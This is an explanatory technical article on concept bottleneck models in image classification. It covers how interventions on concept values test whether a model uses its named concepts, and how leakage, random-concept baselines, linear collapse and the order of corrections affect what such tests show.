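# Testing concept-to-class mappings by intervening on concept activations, and how the result depends on layer depth

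## What a concept-to-class mapping is and when it is meaningful

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first computes a number for each of a fixed list of properties with ordinary names, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked bill", and then computes the species from those numbers alone. The properties are called concepts, the numbers are concept values, and the second step is the concept-to-class mapping. The design appeals to people who want to inspect a network, because they can read the concept values and change them. A birdwatcher who disagrees with a high value for "hooked bill" can overwrite it and see whether the predicted species changes.

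Researchers call such an overwrite an intervention. It can correct mistakes, and it can also test whether the network uses a concept as its name implies. If it does, switching on "yellow belly" should move the prediction towards species with yellow bellies. In ordinary networks without a concept layer, a tester can run a similar test by editing the activations of an internal layer, and the result can then depend on that layer's depth. Interpreting any of these results requires knowing what the second step received during training, what kind of number a concept value is, and who or what supplied the concept labels.

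### The encoder, the head and how they train

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an older idea that end-to-end networks had surpassed in accuracy. A concept encoder g maps the input x to k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a class head f maps those values to class scores. The network therefore computes f(g(x)), and the input can affect the class only through ĉ. To turn an existing classifier into a concept bottleneck model (CBM), they resize one layer to k units and add a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. Their bird model uses an Inception-v3 image network as g and a single linear layer as f, so each class score is a weighted sum of concept values. Their other model grades knee osteoarthritis from x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as joint space narrowing, and its head is a small three-layer network.

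Each training example has an input x, annotated concept values c and a class y. The concept loss L_C measures how far each ĉ_j is from c_j, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the predicted class is from y. The two losses can be combined in three ways, and the most important difference between these for later testing is the input the head is trained on.

Independent training fits f and g separately. The head sees only annotated values, exact 0s and 1s in the bird case, and receives the encoder's imperfect output for the first time at test time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's output, so the head sees the encoder's numbers, errors included, and can adjust to them. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

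L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j).

Here too the head takes the encoder's outputs as input, but the task loss now also updates g, so the concept values can shift to make classification easier. The weight λ on the concept loss controls how far they shift. As λ approaches 0, the concept loss no longer affects training, leaving an ordinary classifier with concept names attached to arbitrary units. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training.

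On the bird task, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a standard network with no concept loss. Koh and colleagues link the joint model's advantage to its freedom to modify the concepts. The joint model's average concept error was about 3%, as low as that of the independent and sequential models, so any change the task loss made to the concept values does not show up in that average.

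The training mode also affects how a head responds to an intervention, which writes an annotated value into the head's input. An independently trained head was trained on such values. A sequentially or jointly trained head was instead trained on g's outputs, which have a different distribution, so part of its response may come from the change in distribution and not from the concept.

### Hard values, probabilities and logits

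A hard concept value is either 0 or 1, while a probability can be anywhere between them. A logit is the unbounded score that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. For example, a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 gives about 0.9.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes a hard CBM as a model whose encoder outputs probabilities, which draws several sets of 0s and 1s from them and averages the head's predictions over the draws. A soft CBM passes the probabilities or logits straight to the head. These graded values allow leakage, which is information about the class or the input beyond the named concepts. For example, the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 for "yellow belly" can encode something unrelated to bellies.

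The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues pass logits to the head. When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, class error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspect that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder. This gives model builders some reason to use logits, but logits are harder to test. A tester can mark a concept as present by setting a hard value or a probability to 1, but a logit would have to be infinite to give a probability of exactly 1. The tester has to pick some large number instead, and the result can depend on which one.

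Some models represent each concept as a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes a general scheme that includes these models. The encoder outputs a vector for each concept, a scoring function turns each vector into the probability that the user reads, and the head predicts the class from the vectors. Overwriting the displayed probability therefore doesn't change the predicted class, so the tester has to replace the vector with one that corresponds to the desired concept value.

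### Concept layers on a frozen backbone

Training a CBM in any of these ways requires concept labels for the training set. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by starting from a trained network and freezing its backbone, the part that turns an image into general features. For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, compute the backbone's activations z for each image, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. A new image's concept value is ⟨z, v⟩/‖v‖², which measures how far its activations extend along v. A sparse linear head, with most of its weights at zero, is trained to predict the classes from these values.

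On birds, this lowers accuracy only slightly, from 61.2% for the original network to 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to a concept list too limited for the finer distinctions. Their hybrid version adds a second linear map directly from z to the class scores, which raises accuracy to 68.0%. Such a map is a bypass, a route from the input to the class that doesn't use the named concepts. They fit it only after freezing the concept layer and the head, so one can remove it and measure the accuracy achieved with the concepts alone.

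A post-hoc model also has a new head, so a test of it applies only to the rebuilt classifier. The original network may have predicted its classes in some other way.

### Where the concept labels come from

In the knee x-ray data, radiologists assessed the concepts for each image. Their assessments are expensive, and much of the work on CBMs uses existing image collections instead.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One crowdworker per photograph marked 312 binary attributes. Koh and colleagues replaced these marks with a majority vote per species and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Later CBM evaluations commonly use this class-level version. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which contains 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of 85 attributes. The table describes only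 classes, as *VL-Taboo* (2022) points out, so in the usual set-up every image of a polar bear has the same 85 values.

Majority voting removes noise, and Koh and colleagues judge the resulting species-level labels mostly true for birds, with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences of sex and age. But voting also makes the labels less faithful to individual images. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level labels with the annotators' original marks and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or about 84% when they counted only the marks that annotators called definite. Some of the mismatch is annotator error, and the rest includes legs and tails that are out of view and variation within a species that voting erases. Under class-level labels, an encoder that recognises the species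 can output that species' concept labels and score perfectly on every concept without using the relevant part of the bird.

Other models can supply the labels too. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features of each class, then filter the list, for instance by deleting phrases too close to a class name. CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, replaces the human annotator. They train each concept unit on top of a frozen backbone so that its activations rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase, and they discard units whose match stays below a cut-off. With 211 such concepts and no human concept labels, their bird model reached 74.3% accuracy. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) uses CLIP's image–text similarity directly as the concept value and initializes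 the head's weights from a GPT-3 prior.

These methods save a lot of labour, but they don't produce an annotated value c for a photograph that is independent of CLIP. A tester who wants to set a concept activation to its true value has to get that value from another source. CLIP's own scores are a doubtful substitute when the concepts are specialised. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable on terms like the "blue whitish veils" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

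### Three claims inside "meaningful"

Someone who calls a concept-to-class mapping meaningful is usually making several claims at once. For a unit named "yellow belly", the tracking claim is that its value is high when the belly in the picture is yellow and low when it is not, and that the belly causes this difference. The direction claim is that the head uses the value as the name implies, so that raising it favours species with yellow bellies over species without them. The sole-route claim is that the decision depends only on the named concepts.

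These claims can fail separately. A unit may track bellies perfectly while the head gives it zero weight, or a bypass may determine the species regardless of the concept values. Saralajew and colleagues report a real case in concept embedding models, a kind of CBM that represents each concept as a vector. They could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the displayed concept scores because the vectors held further information about the class, which is evidence against the sole-route claim. The scores also barely changed when the researchers covered the part of the bird that a concept names, which is evidence against tracking.

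For a linear head, the direction claim can be stated exactly. Let w_A and w_B be the weights that connect "yellow belly" to species A and species B. Raising the concept value by 1 changes A's score minus B's score by w_A − w_B, which should be positive if A has a yellow belly and B does not. Both weights may well be positive, so looking at only one can mislead. A nonlinear head has no such constant, and the effect of one concept can depend on the values of all the others.

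With either kind of head, the direction claim is about the network, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis severity even if causing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis. Such a model would be behaving correctly if its prediction changed a lot when the swelling value was edited.

An intervention tests the direction claim directly because it changes only the overwritten value in the head's input. It only partly tests the sole-route claim. If the tester overwrites all k values, the output of a strict CBM can no longer depend on the photograph, so a prediction that still varies with the photograph is evidence of a bypass. This test cannot detect leakage inside the concept values, because overwriting a value also deletes the information leaked into it.

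An intervention presupposes that a concept's activation tracks the concept in the image. Once the tester replaces that activation, the encoder no longer affects the head's input for that concept, so a given head would respond the same way whether the encoder had computed the old value from the belly, the background or noise. Koh and colleagues therefore hold that the validity of interventions depends on how well the predicted concepts ĉ align with the true concepts c. They estimate this alignment from concept accuracy on held-out images, and note that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high accuracy if the held-out set is skewed.

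Saralajew and colleagues explain that the problem goes beyond a missing guarantee, using the example of a "curved beak" score that actually tracks the species. The head learns to use that score as evidence of species. If a person then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the new number means something different from what it meant in training, and the change in the prediction no longer reflects anyone's judgement about the beak. Espinosa Zarlenga is more confident in interventions and calls them an operational test of whether a model uses concepts correctly when it predicts. But he lists the accuracy of the concept values as a separate requirement, so they disagree less than they seem to.

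### What a sanity check is

A sanity check is a test that any sound explanation must pass. Passing it does not prove the explanation sound.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the idea to pictures that highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Plain gradient maps did change, which did not rule them out but did not show that they were right either. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would be a step towards stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods. Failures also need careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test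 depends on the data, and Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this.

The same is true of a concept intervention. If switching on "yellow belly" doesn't change the head's output, or moves it the wrong way, that is evidence against the direction claim, provided the edit was fair. If the output moves the right way, the claim has passed one test, but the unit may still be responding to something other than bellies.

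## Why accuracy and readable weights do not settle the question

People who present a new CBM usually point to its accuracy at predicting the class and to a table of the concepts with the largest weights for each class, such as "yellow belly" and "hooked bill" for a bird species. But a network can be accurate and have a plausible table even if its concept values have nothing to do with their names.

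### Classifying with random concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built meaningless concept layers. They took a frozen backbone with d activations and replaced a post-hoc model's learned concept directions with k random ones, drawing every entry from a standard normal distribution and scaling each direction to length 1. They trained only the head, a sparse linear layer.

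They ran this on the bird photographs in CUB, the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Elements, a synthetic set of coloured and textured shapes. As k grew, class accuracy approached that of the same backbone with an ordinary classifier and no concept layer. Post-hoc models that learned their concepts from labelled images, CLIP scores or an object detector did only marginally better than models using the same number of random directions.

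They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's activations from the random values, and its error fell steadily as k grew. So the random values preserve much of what the backbone computed, and the head can use that information.

Suppose a backbone has two activations, a₁ and a₂. The concept layer computes a₁ + a₂, which somebody has named "yellow belly", and a₁ − a₂, which somebody has named "hooked bill". The head can recover both activations exactly for any photograph, because half the sum of the two concept values is a₁ and half their difference is a₂. For example, if a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the concept values are 3 and 1, and the head can compute (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

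Suppose the original classifier scores species A as 3a₁ − a₂, which is 5 here. A head that adds the "yellow belly" value to twice the "hooked bill" value gets 3 + 2 = 5, and it agrees with the original score on every photograph. From its weights, a reader might infer that species A depends twice as much on a hooked bill as on a yellow belly, but swapping the two names would not change any prediction.

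Schmalwasser and colleagues construct such a head for the general case under three assumptions:

- The activations z lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional activation space. One can then write z = Ut, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace and t holds m coordinates.
- The original classifier is linear up to its final softmax, so it computes softmax(Wz).
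- The concept values are ĉ = σ(Pz), where P is a random Gaussian matrix with k ≥ m rows and σ is an invertible function such as tanh.

The head first undoes σ, which gives Pz = PUt. The matrix PU has k rows and m columns, and because P is random its columns are linearly independent with probability 1. Its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ therefore recovers t exactly. Multiplying by U gives back z, and the original weights W do the rest:

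f(ĉ) = softmax(W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(ĉ)).

This head gives the same class probabilities as the original classifier, and its construction never uses the meaning of a concept. It needs only m concepts, which may be far fewer than d, since earlier studies suggest that the activations of trained networks lie near low-dimensional surfaces. Those surfaces are usually curved, so Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how well random projections preserve distances. The number of concepts required then grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. In the curved case, a suitable head may have to be non-linear, and the argument shows only that one exists, not that training will find it. In the experiments, an ordinary trained linear head did nearly as well with random concepts as with learned ones, which partly fills that gap.

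These results show that class accuracy can't distinguish learned concepts from random ones, but they don't prove that learned concepts are meaningless. To examine learned concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a test where the true concepts are known. Each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They measured each model's accuracy with its own trained head, then replaced that head with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes.

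| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, correct fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would score about 3%. The trained heads compensated almost perfectly for concept values that did not match their names, so their accuracy did not reveal the mismatch. The 4% is not an estimate for photographs, though. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to the difference between its natural training images and geometric shapes on a white background.

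### Two linear layers make one

Random directions are an extreme case of a more general weakness. In many recent CBMs a linear layer computes the concept values from frozen backbone features, ĉ = W_c z, and a linear head then computes the class scores, W_f ĉ + b. Substituting one into the other gives

W_f W_c z + b = Wz + b, where W = W_f W_c.

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the whole network is one linear classifier on the backbone features. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem and argue that it makes such a model's behaviour independent of its concept set.

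With few concepts, the choice of concept directions limits which classifiers are possible. Each class's weight vector in W must be a linear combination of these k directions, so W has rank at most k. Once the directions span all d dimensions of the feature space, which takes at least d concepts, the head can reproduce any linear classifier.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) bounds the error from approximating a linear classifier on d-dimensional features with k random concepts, and shows how quickly the bound falls as k grows. Let w be the classifier's weights and λ the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. The best approximation has an expected squared error of at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k is below d, and zero otherwise.

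The collapse matters most when the backbone is frozen. Koh and colleagues' bird model also ends in two linear layers, but the concept loss trained the network beneath them, so the features had to support the concepts.

Tapli and colleagues tested linear models on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They replaced a relevant concept list with 2,500 random letter strings, and in another test with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. A vision-language model can score any string against an image, so the encoder can learn concept values even for "hboxpfschan". The linear models still exceeded 85% accuracy. The strings outnumber the 2,048 features that a standard ResNet-50 backbone outputs, so the rank limit need not have lowered accuracy.

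The paper's remedy is an encoder with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which stops the matrices from merging. (The abstract places this non-linear step after the concept values, but the method and experiments have it inside the encoder.) With this encoder, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and results varied more between runs.

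The change also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training the head to imitate a linear classifier fitted directly to the backbone (distillation). This raised the non-linear model's accuracy to 85.56%, compared with 91.30% for the direct classifier.

The 25-point drop offers limited reassurance because accuracy with meaningless concepts is still roughly 60%, on a task where guessing scores 1%. The ReLU prevents an exact collapse into one matrix, but the scores of random strings can still carry plenty of information about the image. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models need further tests for leakage. They also suggest that developers routinely compare relevant and irrelevant concept lists. This is a good suggestion, since if a model does equally well with both, its accuracy is not evidence that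 its concepts are meaningful.

They also propose a way to grade a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts dominate. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the relevant ImageNet100 list scored 3.66 and the random strings 4.57, close to the maximum of about 4.61. But with CLIP, the relevant list and the Roman-law list were almost tied, at 4.479 and 4.480. On CUB, the legal terms even got a lower, and so better, CLIP score than the human-annotated bird attributes, 4.422 against 4.456. The grade therefore depends heavily on the scoring model.

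Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts the head uses, comparing CBMs at the same "number of effective concepts", for instance five. In the two-activation example, a head restricted to one of the two values could no longer compute 3a₁ − a₂. The limit makes it harder to rebuild a classifier from meaningless directions and shortens the weight table, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining values mean what they should. Their own method, which trains on Grounding DINO's labels, is the one that fell to 4% on Elements with the correct fixed head.

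Random concepts have also exposed weaknesses in more specialised measures. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes that any measure of faithfulness should give lower scores to explanations built on random concepts, and reports that earlier measures fail this check.

### How a soft value can carry the class

Leakage can occur even when every concept prediction is correct. For example, if species A and B both have yellow bellies, the encoder might output 0.62 for photographs of A and 0.71 for photographs of B. Both values are above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so they count as "yellow belly present" and concept accuracy is perfect.

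The head, however, receives the numbers themselves, so it can use the "yellow belly" value to separate two species that both have yellow bellies. Suppose its score for B minus its score for A is 100 × (ĉ − 0.665). The difference is −4.5 for the first bird and +4.5 for the second, and a softmax over the two species gives the correct one about 99% confidence each time.

The capacity grows quickly with the number of concepts. If three concept values can each take four distinguishable levels above 0.5, the encoder can output "present, present, present" in 4³ = 64 ways, enough to label 64 species.

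Joint training rewards the encoder for producing such a gap. Sequential training doesn't, but the gap may exist anyway, perhaps because B's bellies are more vivid, and the head can learn to use it. An independently trained head cannot learn to use the gap.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) both described this problem. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), Margeloiu's group found that models trained jointly or sequentially tend to encode extra information about the input, and that independent training best meets the aims of a CBM. But under all three training methods, concepts often had no basis in meaningful parts of the input.

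*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi et al., 2022) links leakage to incomplete concept lists. If the named concepts don't determine the class, other information in the image improves the prediction, so training favours a network that passes this information through the concept activations. The paper's hard CBMs make concept values binary, which removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.71. Binary values can still leak information, for example if the encoder wrongly marks an irrelevant concept as present for only one species.

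### Predicting a concept and encoding only that concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training objective encourages leakage. The concept loss is low when ĉ_j accurately predicts whether concept j is present, whatever other information ĉ_j contains. For example, the sign of a logit of 2.047 could indicate "yellow belly" while its last two digits indicate species 47. An encoder with outputs like this could have perfect concept accuracy and still pass the class directly to the head.

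The concept loss increases the mutual information I(ĉ_j; c_j), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on I(ĉ_j; x | c_j), the information ĉ_j contains about the image x beyond the true value c_j. If this information is zero, the values of ĉ_j for two yellow-bellied birds differ only by chance. They call the resulting model a minimal concept bottleneck model.

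For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder outputs a number and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty grows with the squared distance between that number and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The probabilities 0.62 and 0.71 correspond to logits of about 0.49 and 0.90. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise makes any remaining gap between them harder to detect. A weight γ controls the strength of the penalty.

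To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues leave some annotated properties out of the concept list. On CUB, for example, they use twelve attribute groups as concepts and hold back the other fifteen. They train one classifier to predict a held-back property from the true concepts c, and a second to predict it from both c and the concept layer's values ĉ. They estimate the leaked information by how much lower the second classifier's log loss is than the first's, then divide that difference by the property's entropy. A score of 0% means that ĉ adds no information about the property beyond what c provides. Their results for an ordinary CBM and for the minimal version with the strictest penalty were as follows.

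| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Class accuracy, CBM | Class accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm. The class is the object's shape, and the named concepts are other properties of the scene that predict shape poorly. The ordinary CBM nevertheless had 100% concept accuracy and 99.9% class accuracy. Closing the leak reduced class accuracy to 24.9%, close to the 24.2% of two other designs that pass hard concept values to the head. Most of the ordinary model's class accuracy therefore came from information outside the named concepts.

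The remedy looks much weaker on natural photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, and the improvement on CUB is within the spread of repeated runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. The classifier used to measure leakage may also miss some of it, and can only detect properties that somebody has annotated. When no annotations are left to hold back, they suggest substitutes such as the oracle impurity score, which measures whether concept values predict one another better than the true labels do. Across the five datasets, its rank correlation with measured leakage ranged from 0.66 to 0.90.

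Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information between the image and the concept layer, including information about the concepts themselves. They report less leakage and, on CUB, higher class accuracy. A jointly trained soft CBM rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and an independently trained hard one from 64.4% to about 69%. On AwA2, several models lost a little accuracy. Class accuracy can therefore rise or fall when leakage is penalised, and the change doesn't show how much leakage remains.

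Accurate concepts do not rule out leakage either. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on true labels from the task's own images. Its concept error on Elements was zero, but the trained head still scored 0.56 on a published leakage measure, where zero means no leakage.

### What changing one value adds

Class accuracy measures how well a head performs on the combinations of concept values its encoder produces, not how the head's scores would change if one value changed and the others stayed the same. Suppose every bird with a yellow belly in some collection also has a yellow breast, and an encoder gives both concepts the same value. A head that puts all its weight on the belly and one that puts it all on the breast will make identical predictions. If a tester switches off "yellow belly" alone, only the first head's scores change.

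Accurate concept predictions don't supply this information either. Koh and colleagues discuss probes, small models that predict a concept from an existing network's activations. They consider high probe accuracy necessary but not sufficient for interpreting the network through concepts, because one can find a direction in the activations that predicts a concept well without knowing how to change that concept alone.

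With a linear head, the difference between two species' weights already gives the effect of an edit, but that effect is evidence about what a concept means only when the tester compares it with what the species look like. In the two-activation example, raising "hooked bill" by 1 adds 2 to the score of species A whether or not A has a hooked bill. Over many pairs of species, arbitrary names like these would match the direction of the change about as often as chance. A tester can estimate that baseline by shuffling the concepts. With a non-linear head, the tester has to make the edit and recompute the class scores.

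## How to run a concept intervention

Consider a bird classifier with three concept values and a linear head that scores two species:

goldfinch score = 2.0 · yellow belly + 1.0 · black crown − 1.5 · hooked bill

shrike score = −1.0 · yellow belly + 0.5 · black crown + 2.5 · hooked bill

For one photograph of a goldfinch, the encoder outputs 0.6 for "yellow belly", 0.8 for "black crown" and 0.9 for "hooked bill". The goldfinch score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.35 = 0.65 and the shrike score is −0.6 + 0.4 + 2.25 = 2.05, so the model predicts a shrike. A tester looks at the photograph, sees that the bill isn't hooked, and sets the "hooked bill" value to 0. The goldfinch score becomes 2.0 and the shrike score becomes −0.2, so the model now predicts a goldfinch.

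This complete intervention on one image moved the prediction in the direction the concept's name implies, since shrikes have hooked bills and goldfinches do not. If the tester had set "yellow belly" to 1 instead, the scores would have been 1.45 for the goldfinch and 1.65 for the shrike. That edit also shifts the scores toward the goldfinch, but the model still predicts a shrike, so a tester who writes down only the predicted species would record no effect. It's better to record the scores as well.

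A test of a whole model repeats this over many images and concepts, and the result depends on several choices along the way.

### Choosing the inputs

Interventions are usually run on the whole test set. Running them only on the images that the model misclassifies saves annotation effort and shows which concepts are behind the errors, so this is a good way to find examples. But accuracy on those images starts at 0% and can only rise, and even random changes to the concept values would fix a few of them. A claim about how well a model responds to interventions should therefore be based on the whole test set, where an edit that spoils a correct prediction lowers accuracy.

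Someone who wants to know how useful interventions would be in practice may prefer to test them on cases where the model is uncertain. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) let a model abstain when its class probability is too close to 0.5 and ask a person to verify some of the concepts. Their score is the share of cases the model ends up deciding minus the average share of concepts the person checked. A model that decides 40% of cases after a person has checked an average of 10% of the concepts would score 0.3.

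It can also help to use images on which the encoder got every concept right. Replacing its predictions with the true values should then change very little, so if the error rises, something is wrong with the edit. One such check revealed a fault, described below, in a common way of handling hidden body parts.

### Choosing the concepts

Editing one concept at a time makes it easy to tell what caused a change in the class scores, but it can also produce combinations of concepts that make no sense. The bird dataset CUB, for example, records wing colour as separate yes-or-no concepts, one per colour. If a tester switches on "red wing" for a bird and leaves "black wing" on, the head receives a combination that may never have appeared in training.

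Koh and colleagues edit related concepts together. They group concepts whose names share a prefix, such as "has_back_pattern". They assume that a person asked about the back will give its actual pattern, which determines the value of every concept in the group.

Concepts in different groups can depend on each other too. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model that uses successive 3D scans to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment. Fixed rules compute some of its concepts from others. For example, a tumour measurement determines a percentage change, which determines whether a threshold has been crossed. When the researchers replaced predicted values with true ones in random order, performance fell below the unedited model's once they had corrected more than two concepts. They attributed this to inconsistencies, since a corrected measurement could appear with a percentage computed from the old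 one. When concepts are linked this way, the tester should correct the whole chain together or recompute the later values from the earlier ones.

Some models make such adjustments themselves. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that someone who tells an ordinary CBM that a bird's primary colour is yellow doesn't thereby make "yellow crown" any more likely. Their model learns a normal distribution over the concept logits, with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the user sets the logit of concept i to η′_i, the mean of every other logit j moves by

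(Σ_ji / Σ_ii)(η′_i − μ_i).

Concepts that usually occur together therefore rise together. This makes each correction more effective but the result harder to interpret as a test, because the class scores respond to several changed concepts at once. To find out how the head uses "yellow belly", the tester has to switch this adjustment off and hold the other concept values fixed.

### Random order or informed order

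A person can check only a limited number of concepts, so the order matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of choosing which concept to correct first. The table lists how many forward or backward passes through the head each one needs for a model with k concepts, and its last column applies each one to the goldfinch photograph.

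| Criterion | Concept corrected first | Passes through head | Choice for the goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (RAND) | Any, with equal probability | 1 | Any |
| Concept uncertainty (UCP) | Value closest to 0.5 | 1 | Yellow belly |
| Concept loss (LCP) | Value furthest from the true value | 1 | Hooked bill |
| Contribution (CCTP) | Largest value times gradient, summed over classes | 3 | Hooked bill |
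| Expected change (ECTP) | Largest expected change in class probabilities | 2k + 2 | Yellow belly |
| Expected uncertainty decrease (EUDTP) | Largest expected fall in the entropy of the class probabilities | 2k + 2 | Hooked bill |

The last two criteria require running the head twice, with the concept set to 0 and then to 1, and weighting the two outcomes by the encoder's probabilities. For the goldfinch, setting "hooked bill" to 0 would change the prediction most, but the encoder gives that value a probability of only 10%. ECTP therefore ranks "yellow belly" slightly higher, with a score of 0.141 against 0.125 for "hooked bill".

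Correcting concepts in order of uncertainty works worst on this photograph. The belly comes first and the crown second. The bill comes last because the encoder's prediction for it is wrong but has high confidence. After two corrections the scores are 1.65 and 1.75, still in favour of the shrike.

Choosing concepts by uncertainty worked very well on CUB's real bird images. Correcting 20 of the 112 concepts in random order reduced the class error by less than 4 percentage points, while correcting the 20 most uncertain ones reduced it by more than 16. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they were chosen by uncertainty. LCP performed exceptionally well on every dataset, but it requires the true concept values in advance, so it is useful only for estimating how much a better criterion could achieve.

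The ranking changes with the data and how the model is trained, though. On SkinCon, a set of skin images labelled with concepts by experts, ECTP did best and the advantage over random order was smaller. On CUB, EUDTP did worse than random order when the head had been trained on the encoder's outputs. On synthetic data, EUDTP was worse than random when no two classes had nearly the same concept values, but it was the best criterion apart from LCP when classes came in groups of ten with similar values. Choosing concepts by uncertainty lost its advantage when the inputs were very noisy. Shin and colleagues suspect that a very inaccurate encoder's uncertainty does little to show where its mistakes are.

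Correcting concepts in groups narrowed the gap between random and uncertainty-based selection. CUB has 28 groups, and halving the error required correcting 11 groups chosen at random or 7 chosen by uncertainty. Each group's score was the average of its concepts' scores, which may discard useful information. Shin and colleagues also found that corrections spread over different groups usually help more than the same number within one group, presumably because the other wing-colour concepts are redundant once the wing colour is known. They got further gains by letting a batch of images share one correction budget, so that hard images could receive more corrections than easy ones.

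The extra computation takes very little time compared with annotation. On CUB, a person took about 0.7 seconds to annotate a concept, while one run of the head took about 0.03 milliseconds. The 226 passes that ECTP needs for 112 concepts take about 7 milliseconds in total.

The order of corrections can also be fixed in advance for all images. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts so that the first few are informative about the class and overlap little with one another. On CelebA, a face-photo dataset with 40 concepts, accuracy was nearly perfect after three corrections.

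Intervening in an informed order measures how little effort a person would need to correct the model. It is poorly suited to testing whether each concept works as named, because the early edits go to a few concepts, often chosen for their large effect on the class. A random order suits that test better because it gives every concept the same chance of an early edit. A tester who has the resources to run both orders should plot the results of each.

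### Deciding what value to write

If the head takes probabilities or hard values, the tester writes 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". If the concept is graded, the tester writes the annotated grade on the scale the head was trained on. In the knee x-ray data of Koh and colleagues, for instance, this means subtracting the training mean from the grade and dividing by the standard deviation.

If the head takes logits as input, Koh and colleagues set the concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training set for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) uses the same rule and explains that this avoids giving the head values outside the range it was trained on.

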